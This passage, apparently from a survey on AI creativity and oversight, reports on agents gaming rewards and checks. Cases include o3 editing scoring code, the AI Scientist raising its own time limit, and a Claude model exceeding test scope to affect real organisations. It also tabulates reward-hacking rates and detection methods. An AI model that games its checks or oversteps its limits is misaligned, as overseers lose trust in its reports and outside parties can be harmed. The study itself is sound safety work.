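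An earlier paper, *Hierarchical reinforcement learning as creative problem solving* (Colin, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2016), classifies ordinary learning the opposite way because it treats whole policies as the solutions. An agent that gradually improves its policy is exploring a space of policies. It transforms the space only when it switches between *options*, which are sub-policies with their own starting and stopping conditions. The paper compares such a switch to a person's sudden insight into a problem. The robot at the fork was therefore exploring under this mapping but transforming under the transition mapping. Calling a learning agent "transformational" is uninformative until someone specifies the mapping and, for two of the three mappings above, the threshold.

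The transition and trajectory mappings are unsuitable for oversight as they stand because N depends on the agent's own policy, so it measures what is usual for that agent. Once the CoastRunners boat had learned to circle its lagoon, circling was its most probable behaviour and lay inside its conceptual space. An overseer watching for aberrations in this sense would have flagged the boat for finishing the race, not for circling.

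These definitions can be applied to oversight, although neither Wiggins nor Lahikainen and colleagues discuss overseers. N then has to describe what the overseer would recognise as a normal way to do the task, while Q remains the agent's policy, V comes from the reward and W comes from the designers' purpose. Wiggins's view of N favours taking it from the overseer, because he holds that the rules of a space should be "in some sense external" to any one agent and agreed within a community, whereas Q characterises the individual. An aberration is then a solution that the agent reaches but that the overseer would not have recognised as a normal way to do the task.

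Overseers have seldom written down their N. Krenn could state his limit once the program had broken it, and the physicists in Lausanne objected to the strained coils only after seeing them in use. But where people have left enough records of how they do a task, as they have in Go, somebody can estimate N from those records.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one) on the fifth line, which went against what Go teachers taught. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalled that Go players were so shocked they thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo might have made a mistake.

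The commentators reacted in much the same way. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes one who said "I think we're seeing an original move" while double-checking his screens for an error. A contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* says that Redmond, the professional commentator, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else because he assumed someone had clicked on the wrong point. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

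The people who had built the program did not understand its play either. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo and watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the coworker narrating the game there was taken aback and paused. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

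Afterwards Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months earlier, attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. Experience had taught people to avoid the move, so they were much less likely to play it than someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 of the board's 361 points that were still empty, who would have picked it about thirty times as often.

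Whether AlphaGo's move 37 was exploratory or transformational depends on which space one compares it with. If N accepts every legal move, move 37 lies inside the space because it broke no rule of Go. In that case the move was exploratory, since AlphaGo searched the legal moves and found a good one.

If N describes human style, we can roughly measure it with the formula for the transition mapping, using the policy of human players in place of the agent's. Placing a stone always has the same immediate result, so N is the probability that a human would play move 37, which is 0.0001. If α is, say, 0.001, the move is an aberration. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, reports in the online discussion that a recent version of its neural network assigns the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. By this measure, the move is about 2,500 times more acceptable by KataGo's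 standards than by those of human players in 2016.

A low probability is a crude sign that a move departs from a style. Many terrible moves would have scored as low as move 37. Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance to a move that a human did play, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. The estimate therefore reflects what players usually do, and is a poor guide to what the best of them can do when they need to.

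Sources disagree about how effective move 37 was. Google Arts & Culture quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calling it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game. KataGo's developer reports that evaluations by stronger modern programs show little change in either side's prospects around that move, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good. The developer's account is better evidence because it is based on those evaluations, while Hassabis was head of the company that made AlphaGo. So move 37 was a good move, but it is famous mostly because it was so unlike human play.

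AlphaGo's aim was to win under the rules of Go, and its designers wanted exactly that, so V and W agreed and nobody had to ask whether the move was a reward hack. This makes Go unusually easy to oversee. Commentators who could not evaluate the move when they saw it only had to wait for the result of the game.

Human players have since adopted the fifth-line shoulder hit, and Fan Hui thinks AlphaGo's play has freed people from tradition. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and others that found human players had improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. KataGo's developer agrees that opening patterns have changed a lot but doubts that this matters much to human results. He thinks players have probably gained more from using the programs to get quick, consistent feedback on their mistakes.

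Wiggins reserves true transformational creativity for a creator that is in some sense aware of the rules it applies, because it has to search among possible sets of rules. He would classify a lucky departure separately, as "serendipitous" creativity. AlphaGo searched for moves that win, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it represented the teachers' rule about third and fourth lines or tried to revise it. On this reading, AlphaGo produced a valued aberration, and the Go players did the transforming when they changed their N to accept it.

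That reading makes the case for transformation arguable, but it fits oversight well. An agent can find a solution outside the overseer's space of solutions without representing that space. People then decide whether to change the space's boundary, and they can decline to, as the physicists did with the tokamak coils.

### Is transformation only exploration of a larger space?

Johnson raises the most direct objection to Boden's distinction. Everything anyone does is physically possible, so every creative act could count as exploring the set of physically possible actions. Johnson borrows a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which grades possibilities as actual, historical, biological, physical or logical. A meat-eating horse is biologically possible, but no population of horses ever lived in conditions that favoured one. A flying horse is physically possible in some form but biologically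 impossible, because bone strength and energy are limited. One person might describe a creative act as a move up this scale, while another might describe the same act as exploring physical possibilities.

Wiggins encounters the same problem in formal terms. Transformation makes sense only if there is a larger set containing solutions outside the conceptual space for the new rules to reach. But once that larger set is defined, it could be called the real conceptual space, and transformation would no longer be needed. Wiggins admits that the boundary between exploring and transforming is "ill-defined" in Boden's account, and that an outside observer often could not tell which had occurred.

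His defence is that searching with a set of rules differs from searching for a better set, even if both are searches. Johnson offers another reply to his own objection, doubting that anyone can meaningfully imagine searching the space of all physically possible actions. If no one can, describing creativity as a search of that space may explain nothing.

The objection shows, as move 37 does, that whether a solution is "exploratory" or "transformational" depends on the choice of space. But an overseer is familiar with only some solutions, and it matters whether an agent's solution is one of them. An unfamiliar solution is no easier to recognise just because some vast set contains it along with the familiar ones.

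Johnson's second challenge is harder to answer. Some spaces allow a searcher to build reusable parts, as circuit designers do when they break a big problem into smaller ones and save the solutions. Someone who builds a vocabulary of such parts has technically only explored the space. Johnson asks whether this might be more transformational than a mundane change to the rules of a trivial space. Ritchie's test can't detect the difference because it only checks whether N has changed. The typology sorts solutions into kinds, but an overseer who wants to know how far a solution is from familiar ones also needs a measure of distance.

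### Is exploratory creativity only exploration?

In *Transformation Is All You Need*, Luke and Cronin argue that exploratory creativity is just search and optimisation, which engineers have studied for over a century. They want researchers to concentrate on transformation instead. They found that only 37 of 755 papers from the field's main conference between 2010 and 2025 discussed it in any meaningful way.

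They also want to drop N. In their model, a searcher has a *topology*, which gives the probability of finding each new solution given the ones already found. Transforming a space means switching to another topology that makes formerly distant solutions easy to reach. They write that a ring of carbon atoms was "not invalid to Kekulé", but so unusual that he was unlikely to see it.

This describes the human response to move 37 rather well, since the move was always legal and players had learned not to consider it. It fits Krenn less well, because his limit of nine was a mistaken belief about what was possible, not just a blind spot. A purely probabilistic model also obscures the distinction between unusual behavior and rule-breaking, which overseers need. Placing two stones in one turn of Go would be improbable, but it would also break the rules, so it would be wrong to call it an unusual style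 of play.

To dismiss exploration is to confuse how a solution arose with how much it matters. Wiggins argues that a solution inside the space may be so hard to find that discovering it is more significant than many transformations of the space. The new cap sets from FunSearch were exploratory relative to the definition mathematicians already had, since they satisfied it, but they were still a major advance.

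Luke and Cronin concede that creativity may mainly be a way for people to get round their biases and limited working memory. If computers have these limits to a much smaller degree, they may have little use for creativity. An agent could then find, by plain search, a solution that a person could reach only by rethinking the problem. The overseer would still have to change how they think to understand the result, even if the agent found it without changing its space of solutions.

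### Does a transformation need something new?

*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) shows that a change of conceptual space does not in general require something novel to set it off, though people tend to assume it does. The paper begins with a story about a customer in a record shop who wants "grey music", a genre the assistant has never heard of. The customer explains it by naming one song after another, and after each song the assistant may revise his idea of the genre. He hears only examples, and the customer never sees his idea, so neither can be sure that he has got it right.

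In the formal version, σ is the sequence of examples so far and M is the learner, which turns any such sequence into a set of rules, M(σ). Those rules define the learner's current conceptual space. A further example *a* is novel if it does not already appear in σ. It is *transformative* if it changes the learner's rules:

M(σ) ≠ M(σ followed by a)

Whether an example has either property depends on the learner and the learner's history. The same song can transform one listener's idea of a genre but not another's.

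The first theorem is that novelty is not sufficient for transformation. The proof uses a learner that gives the same answer whatever songs it is given. Any new song is novel to this learner, but none is transformative because the answer never changes. Espírito Santo and colleagues point out that good learners eventually behave similarly. If a genre contains infinitely many songs, a learner that succeeds in identifying it must at some point stop changing its rules, although new songs keep arriving.

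The second theorem is that novelty is not necessary either. The proof uses a learner whose answer depends only on how many songs it has heard, so replaying an old song changes its answer. Espírito Santo and colleagues also offer a more realistic learner, which attaches a confidence score to its rules and raises the score when a song fits. This example is weaker than it looks, because the score can change while the rules still pick out exactly the same songs. The change counts as a transformation only because the definition compares the rules as written. The researchers leave for future work a definition that compares the sets of songs.

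If a learner ignores the order and repetition of its examples, only a new example can change its rules, because the rules depend just on which examples it has met. People do not seem to learn this way. Espírito Santo and colleagues observe that the same thing can change a person's mind more than once.

These theorems rest on single counterexamples, so they show that neither novelty nor transformation implies the other, but not how often the two occur together in practice. Almost every complete game of Go is a new sequence of moves, but hardly any of them change how people think about Go. Libratus's huge poker bets came close to the opposite case, transformation without novelty, because experts had often seen weak players make such bets. According to Dharna and colleagues, experts took these bets seriously only after losing to Libratus, and the bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes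 games. They were new only if the description includes when Libratus made them and with what balance of strong and weak hands.

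## What agents have found: the documented cases

Researchers have mostly passed on stories like Libratus's defeat of the poker professionals by word of mouth, and scientific papers seldom describe them in any detail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this is because surprise is subjective, surprising results have often got in the way of the question researchers were studying, and papers tend to describe only the final successful experiment.

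Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by sending a call to mailing lists for people who work on evolutionary search in computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors. Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues, including two of the same organisers, did much the same for the rest of AI. They advertised on social media and wrote directly to researchers who had already told them a suitable story, sometimes over drinks at a conference. Sixteen of their 26 accounts are new, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers.

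Both collections group the stories by the kind of surprise. Grouping them by the assumption that failed would be more useful to an overseer, because someone has to fix that assumption.

### Assumptions about good play

Libratus played one-on-one against top professionals in no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player may bet any amount, and was judged by how much money it won. Noam Brown, who led the project, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that professionals would usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

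Some arithmetic shows why such a bet can work. A player who calls a bet of B into a pot of P risks B to win P + B, so calling breaks even if it wins with probability

B / (P + 2B)

A player facing a $100 bet into a $100 pot must win one third of the time to break even on a call. If the bet is $10,000, that rises to almost one half. In the simplest model, nearly half of the bettor's $10,000 bets can therefore be bluffs without making it profitable to call. Weak players who bet everything on bad hands get the balance between bluffs and strong hands wrong, and opponents can exploit this.

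Brown saw that the strategy was working when experts with the second-best possible hand took five minutes to make a decision. The professionals lost even though his team gave them a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day, which is information poker players rarely get.

Diplodocus, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves. Players command the European powers in the years before the First World War. The agent's reward depended on the game's outcome. Experienced players build armies when they play Germany, because fleets can do little to defend it. Playing Germany, Diplodocus built mainly fleets, sent them against Scandinavia and left the border with France weak.

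Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a sister program, told Dharna and colleagues that the opening was extremely effective. Most people playing France did not attack when they could, because they did not see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. The opening therefore worked partly because of what opponents believed, and it might do worse against people who have heard about it.

Zijlstra has adopted some of the agent's ideas but not the full German opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of ruining a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues attribute this difference between him and the agent to training on expected reward, which gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. How much weight those outcomes deserve is a matter of taste in a board game, but the physicists in Lausanne had a stronger reason to care about them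 because they could have damaged their only tokamak.

Neither program needed correcting. Its designers wanted it to win, and the mistaken assumption belonged to the human experts.

### Assumptions about the reward

The AI company OpenAI had included CoastRunners, the boat-racing game, in a set of racing games for testing agents. Its researchers assumed that a boat's points would reflect how well it raced. Human players understand that the points for hitting targets are secondary to the race. The agent that circled the lagoon caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but someone who saw only its score would have thought it had succeeded.

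The reward only partly explains the circling, since the same reward could have produced a decent racer on another track. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course's designers had placed the targets differently or left out the lagoon.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, had a similar fault. A separate agent controls each soldier, and the agents have to cooperate to destroy the enemy quickly. A reward for victory alone gives them little to learn from, so the designers also rewarded damage, measured as lost hit points or shield points. They expected the agents to collect this reward by killing the enemy.

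One of the game's armies, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. If a Protoss unit has 100 hit points and 60 shield points, killing it outright counts as 160 points of damage. The agents can instead strip its shield for 60 points, wait for the shield to recover and strip it again. After three rounds they have 180 points, and the unit is still alive to be attacked again. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned this cycle and spared units they could have destroyed.

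Changing a scoring rule to close one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah, whose experiments Lehman and colleagues describe, evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures shaped like a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Judged by the scores alone, jumping had improved nearly tenfold, and someone had to look at the creatures to see that none of them had jumped.

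Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what people meant to select for and what they did select for. Nobody has counted the cases, so this is an informed guess based on long experience.

### Assumptions about the environment

In experiments by Baker and others (2020), two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with walls, ramps and movable blocks that they could lock in place. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The researchers hoped the agents would find strategies that people might try.

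In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the yard had no boundary, so the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the yard and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then developed the strategies the researchers wanted. The hiders learned to close off rooms with blocks and lock the blocks in place, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls.

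Then the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it across the yard to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so they could still move while standing on a box. The hiders exploited another flaw, pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall and out of the game.

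Building a fort and surfing on a box both won games under the same reward. The difference was that surfing relied on the simulated box moving in a way the researchers did not think a box would. Calling the surfing a bug is reasonable, but only because the researchers wanted behaviour that would make sense outside the simulator.

Other agents in the StarCraft challenge learned to let the game's built-in program fight for them. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about experiments without the extra reward for damage. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which they controlled their soldiers. The built-in program then took over and fought competently. Rewarding the result had removed the incentive to farm shields, but the agents could still earn the reward when the program won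 for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened.

The evolved radio relied on something outside the computer. Bird and Layzell (2002) used evolution to connect transistors on a board of programmable switches. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use capacitors to set the frequency, so Bird and Layzell removed them to force an unusual design. Circuits scored points for producing any signal, for coming close to the target frequency and for staying steady.

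One circuit scored almost perfectly, but on an oscilloscope its frequency jumped about. It was amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than oscillating, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The test sampled the output for two thousandths of a second, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some stray signals stayed steady for that long. Both the reward and the environment had failed, because the test gave a high score to amplified noise and the designers had not thought of the room as part of the circuit.

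A solution can be genuine and still depend on its surroundings. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that correctly told two frequencies apart, but only at the temperature of his laboratory. The circuit also exploited quirks of one particular chip, and it performed worse when he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit. Anyone who tested it only on his bench would have approved it, even though it would have failed at a different temperature.

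### What a collection of surprises can support

Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". This request excluded agents that behaved as intended, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Twenty-six surprises would be much more serious in a thousand experiments than in ten million. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers experience surprise, although the results would still depend on what people remember and report.

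Collections of documented exploits leave out the cases that nobody noticed. People found most of the collected exploits because the behaviour was absurd or the score was suspiciously good. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and it produced nearly perfect results almost at once. He eventually traced them to a force so large that its value in the simulator overflowed to zero. He would have had much less reason to investigate an exploit that raised the score a little and looked like ordinary competence.

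Charles Ofria's simulated organisms came closer to escaping notice. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pass the test by not reproducing when they received its fixed inputs. Ofria found out only because he also measured reproduction rates in the main population, which had started to climb again.

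The details of these accounts are generally more reliable than hearsay because most come from people who did the work, but they do contain some mistakes. For example, Dharna and colleagues wrongly describe Libratus as a neural-network program and CoastRunners as an Atari game, though neither error affects the account of what the programs did.

These problems do not undermine claims that need only one good example. The CoastRunners case refutes the idea that an agent with a better-than-human score must have done the task, and Libratus shows that experts can reject an effective strategy for years. The stories also show that different kinds of algorithms produce exploits. Evolution produced a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, and reinforcement learning produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues make the broader claim that creativity and mischief are "the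 rule and not the exception" for AI agents, but the stories cannot establish this because the call for them asked only for surprises.

### Whether language-model agents are different

Evaluators can more easily measure how often agents built on language models exploit flaws in a task, because they can run the same model on the same task many times. These agents also find different things to exploit, since their solutions are often computer programs, which can sometimes access the code that scores them. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that plans and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When one took too long, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

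METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, describes more elaborate cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), mainly involving OpenAI's o3. On some programming tasks, o3 altered the scoring code or fetched the answer that its own would be compared with, and so got an excellent score without doing the work.

METR sees an important difference between modern language models and the CoastRunners agent. The boat agent had no concept of a race, so ignorance could explain its behaviour, whereas a modern language model can usually describe what the user wants. When METR showed o3 one of o3's own plans for an exploit and asked whether it adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user intended.

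The model's answer afterwards shows only that it can recognise an exploit when asked. METR has better evidence from the reasoning o3 wrote before acting. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over the hidden reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and sent back the 15 most suspicious examples along with 10 random ones. METR's staff read them and confirmed that the flagged examples contained reasoning about exploits, much like the reasoning o3 described in its output. The model is therefore unlikely to have acted out of ignorance in at least some of these cases. METR acknowledges that it may treat the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

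Language models also have strategies before they train on a task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested them in small text-based worlds where the agent sees one reward and a hidden one measures safety. Without any training on the task, leading models scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden one in several worlds. Further reinforcement learning did not fix this in smaller models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These smaller models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before finding the safe one.

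Many of these exploits are not very novel. A person would recognise tampering with a marking scheme at once, and METR says that o3 used straightforward methods and described them openly. The boat agent had to find its lagoon by trial and error, but a language model may apply a form of cheating that its training data describes. People can do this too, though METR, which paid human testers for high scores on its tasks, knows of only one who used the kind of exploit o3 did. The testers also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

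### Measured rates

A rate of reward hacking depends on what the evaluators divide by. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only cases where there is something to exploit:

hacking rate = responses that exploit the task / examples in which an exploit is possible

METR instead divided by all runs on HCAST, its large set of software tasks. If ten tasks out of a hundred had a loophole and an agent exploited five of them, dividing by only the tasks with a loophole would give 50 per cent, while METR's method would give 5 per cent.

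Several later tests allow rough comparisons. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a software engineer's one-week project to repeat one of METR's experiments, in which o3 had to speed up a program that trains a language model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks that require software tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the company's own tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that document, lists rates for coding and computer-use tasks that cannot be completed honestly. The last column of the table gives the rate after the evaluators added an instruction to discourage exploits. METR's figures in that column come from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit institute that studies the risks of AI.

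| Task | Model | Published | Rate | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST software tasks (METR) | o3, early version | June 2025 | 0.7% | Not tested |
| Speeding up training, 20 runs per prompt (MIRI, from METR) | o3 | June 2025 | 80% | 95% |
| Speeding up training, 10 runs per prompt (replication) | o3 | After June 2025 | 100% | 30% |
| Tasks with software tools (*Reward Hacking Benchmark*) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | May 2026 | 13.9% | Not given |
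| Tasks with software tools (*Reward Hacking Benchmark*) | Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2026 | 0% | Not given |
| Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
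| Impossible computer-use tasks (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 13.3% | 3.8% |

How often agents use exploits can depend more on the task than on the model. METR found exploits in roughly 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, more than 43 times the rate on HCAST. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried an exploit in every run. METR suggests that exploits were more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and ran in different software. Impossible tasks also raise the rate because honest attempts are bound to fail, so results from them are weak evidence about ordinary work, where honest attempts often succeed.

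Telling a model not to cheat has mixed results. In METR's test, the cheating rate was 95 per cent with the instruction and 80 per cent without it. The difference is only three runs out of twenty and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. In the replication, clearer instructions also failed, but an instruction that gave more detail about the situation cut the number of runs with cheating from ten out of ten to three, a drop too large to dismiss as luck. The added instruction roughly halved Mythos Preview's cheating rate on coding problems, but Opus 4.6's rate on computer-use tasks was higher with such an instruction than without one.

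Newer models often cheat less on these tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark, found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited tasks less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 went against this pattern on problems with ambiguous instructions, but the benchmark had only nine of these, compared with 145 clear ones. *EvilGenie* also suggests that exploits may just be moving to harder tasks, because a model has no need to cheat on a problem it can solve.

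The measured rate of loophole use also depends on how long an agent keeps working. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played series of text games and could remember earlier games in the same series. The games contained loopholes whose use the researchers could check automatically. Models often needed several wins and losses to find the loophole, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. A test that stopped after the first game would have found no loophole use in many of these models.

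In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. The figure applies only to that set-up, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

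Every such count misses undetected exploits. METR tried two ways of finding exploits in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking unusually high scores found three, and asking another language model to read the transcripts found four, including two of the same ones. Ecologists use two overlapping samples like these to estimate the size of an animal population, and their formula gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 exploits, one more than the five METR had found. The formula assumes the two methods miss cases independently, but both would probably miss a subtle exploit with an unremarkable score, so six is more likely to be too low than too high.

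The difficulty remains in larger searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Only 9.2 million of those showed enough sign of internet access to pass the first stage of the search, and a model without access could not break into outside systems. A rate of four in 481 million therefore understates how often models gained unauthorised access when they had the opportunity.

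## Measuring how far a solution lies from what is known

Anthropic could narrow 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million because it knew to look for signs of internet access. A strategy nobody has thought of has no known signs, so an overseer who wants to find it among many ordinary solutions needs a general measure of how far a solution lies from what people already know. Researchers have built such measures from distances, probabilities, changes of belief, prediction errors and expert ratings. These measures can give different results for the same solution because each compares it with something different.

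### Distance from earlier solutions

One way to compare two solutions is to record a few measured features of each, its *behaviour descriptors*, and calculate how far apart they are. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built this into *novelty search*, a form of evolutionary search that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how well they do the task. Their score for a candidate x, which they call sparseness, is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

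ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) adds a function to the formula that maps each candidate to its descriptors, which makes it clear that the distance is between descriptors, not between candidates.

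Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends led close to the goal, using the robot's final position as the descriptor. When they rewarded closeness to the goal, the search solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs because it got stuck in the dead ends. When they rewarded novelty, it succeeded in 39. They then removed two of the outer walls, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now be rewarded for ending at a slightly different spot outside, without learning anything about the maze.

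The Pokémon Red agent that got stuck near the flowers had a similar problem. Dharna and colleagues quote its developer, Whidden, who explains that the program compared shrunken images of the screens and counted a screen as new if it had no close match. The descriptor was therefore the picture, and any new combination of moving objects could earn a reward. Ten objects that each cycle independently through four images can produce more than a million different screens.

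Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The fix worked because the animations changed the picture less than a new place did. It would fail in a game where something important, such as a key appearing in a corner, changed fewer pixels than a moving wave.

### How a change of units reverses the order

The sparseness score depends on the units of the descriptors. Suppose a researcher describes walking robots by how far they travel and how high they lift their feet. Three earlier gaits covered 0, 2 and 3 metres, and all lifted the feet by 0.1 metres. New gait A covers 6 metres and also lifts the feet by 0.1 metres. New gait B covers 2.5 metres and lifts the feet by 0.3 metres.

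With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of both new gaits are the ones that covered 2 and 3 metres. If the researcher records everything in metres, the scores are

A: (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5

B: √(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54 from each neighbour, so the average is 0.54

Gait A looks more than six times as novel as gait B. If the researcher records foot lift in centimetres instead, gait B's difference in lift becomes 20 rather than 0.2:

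A: (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5

B: √(0.5² + 20²) ≈ 20.0 from each neighbour, so the average is 20.0

Gait B now looks nearly six times as novel as gait A, although neither robot has changed.

A common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. *SpecEvo* (2026), a program search guided by language models, does this with the features of the programs in its archive. Standardising removes the effect of units, but the scale then depends on which earlier solutions are in the archive. The three earlier gaits all had the same foot lift, so its standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible. *SpecEvo* sets such a feature to zero for every solution, which here would erase the only difference that makes gait B unusual.

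Salehi and Coninx (2021) note in *BR-NS* that straight-line distance becomes less meaningful as the number of recorded features grows. The squared distance between two random points in a square has a standard deviation equal to 84 per cent of its average. In 400 dimensions that falls to 6 per cent, so all the points are about equally far apart.

Real behaviour is not random, though. Lehman and Stanley also described their maze robot by 200 positions along its route, or 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. They credit their algorithm, which tries simple neural networks before complex ones. The robot's position at one moment also limits where it can be at the next, which probably helped.

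### A grid of behaviours

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, so that the descriptors together form a grid of cells. A user who wants fast robots might choose height and weight as descriptors. The program searches for the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on.

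It starts by placing some random designs in their cells. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's descriptors and performance. The copy takes the cell that matches its descriptors if that cell is empty or holds a worse design. Novelty therefore becomes a yes-or-no matter:

x is new if the cell b(x) is empty

where b(x) is the cell that the descriptors of x point to. The user has to choose few descriptors because, as Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, point out, the number of cells grows exponentially. With ten intervals each, two descriptors give 100 cells and ten descriptors give ten billion.

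Mouret and Clune explain that a cell may stay empty because no design with those features can exist or because the search has failed to find one. An empty cell looks the same either way. Batra and others (2024), whose account Dharna and colleagues include, mistook a design the search had not found for an impossible one. They were looking for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move forward, and their descriptors were the proportions of time that each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that the proportion could not be zero for both feet, since a walker has to touch the ground with something.

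Most experiments of this kind end a run as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra's team removed that rule. The robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet rarely touching the ground. If the team had kept the rule, the cell would probably have stayed empty, and they would have had no reason to doubt their explanation.

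The grid recorded this gait as new, but only as walking with very little foot contact. A robot that moved on its hands would land in the same cell. MAP-Elites keeps one design per cell, so it would discard the worse performer, and the archive would not show that the search had found two different ways to move with so little foot contact.

Even a well-chosen grid fails if solutions can be placed in a cell without having the features it represents. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, built a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills needed to solve them. They aimed to fill a grid of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, one for each possible combination of ten skills.

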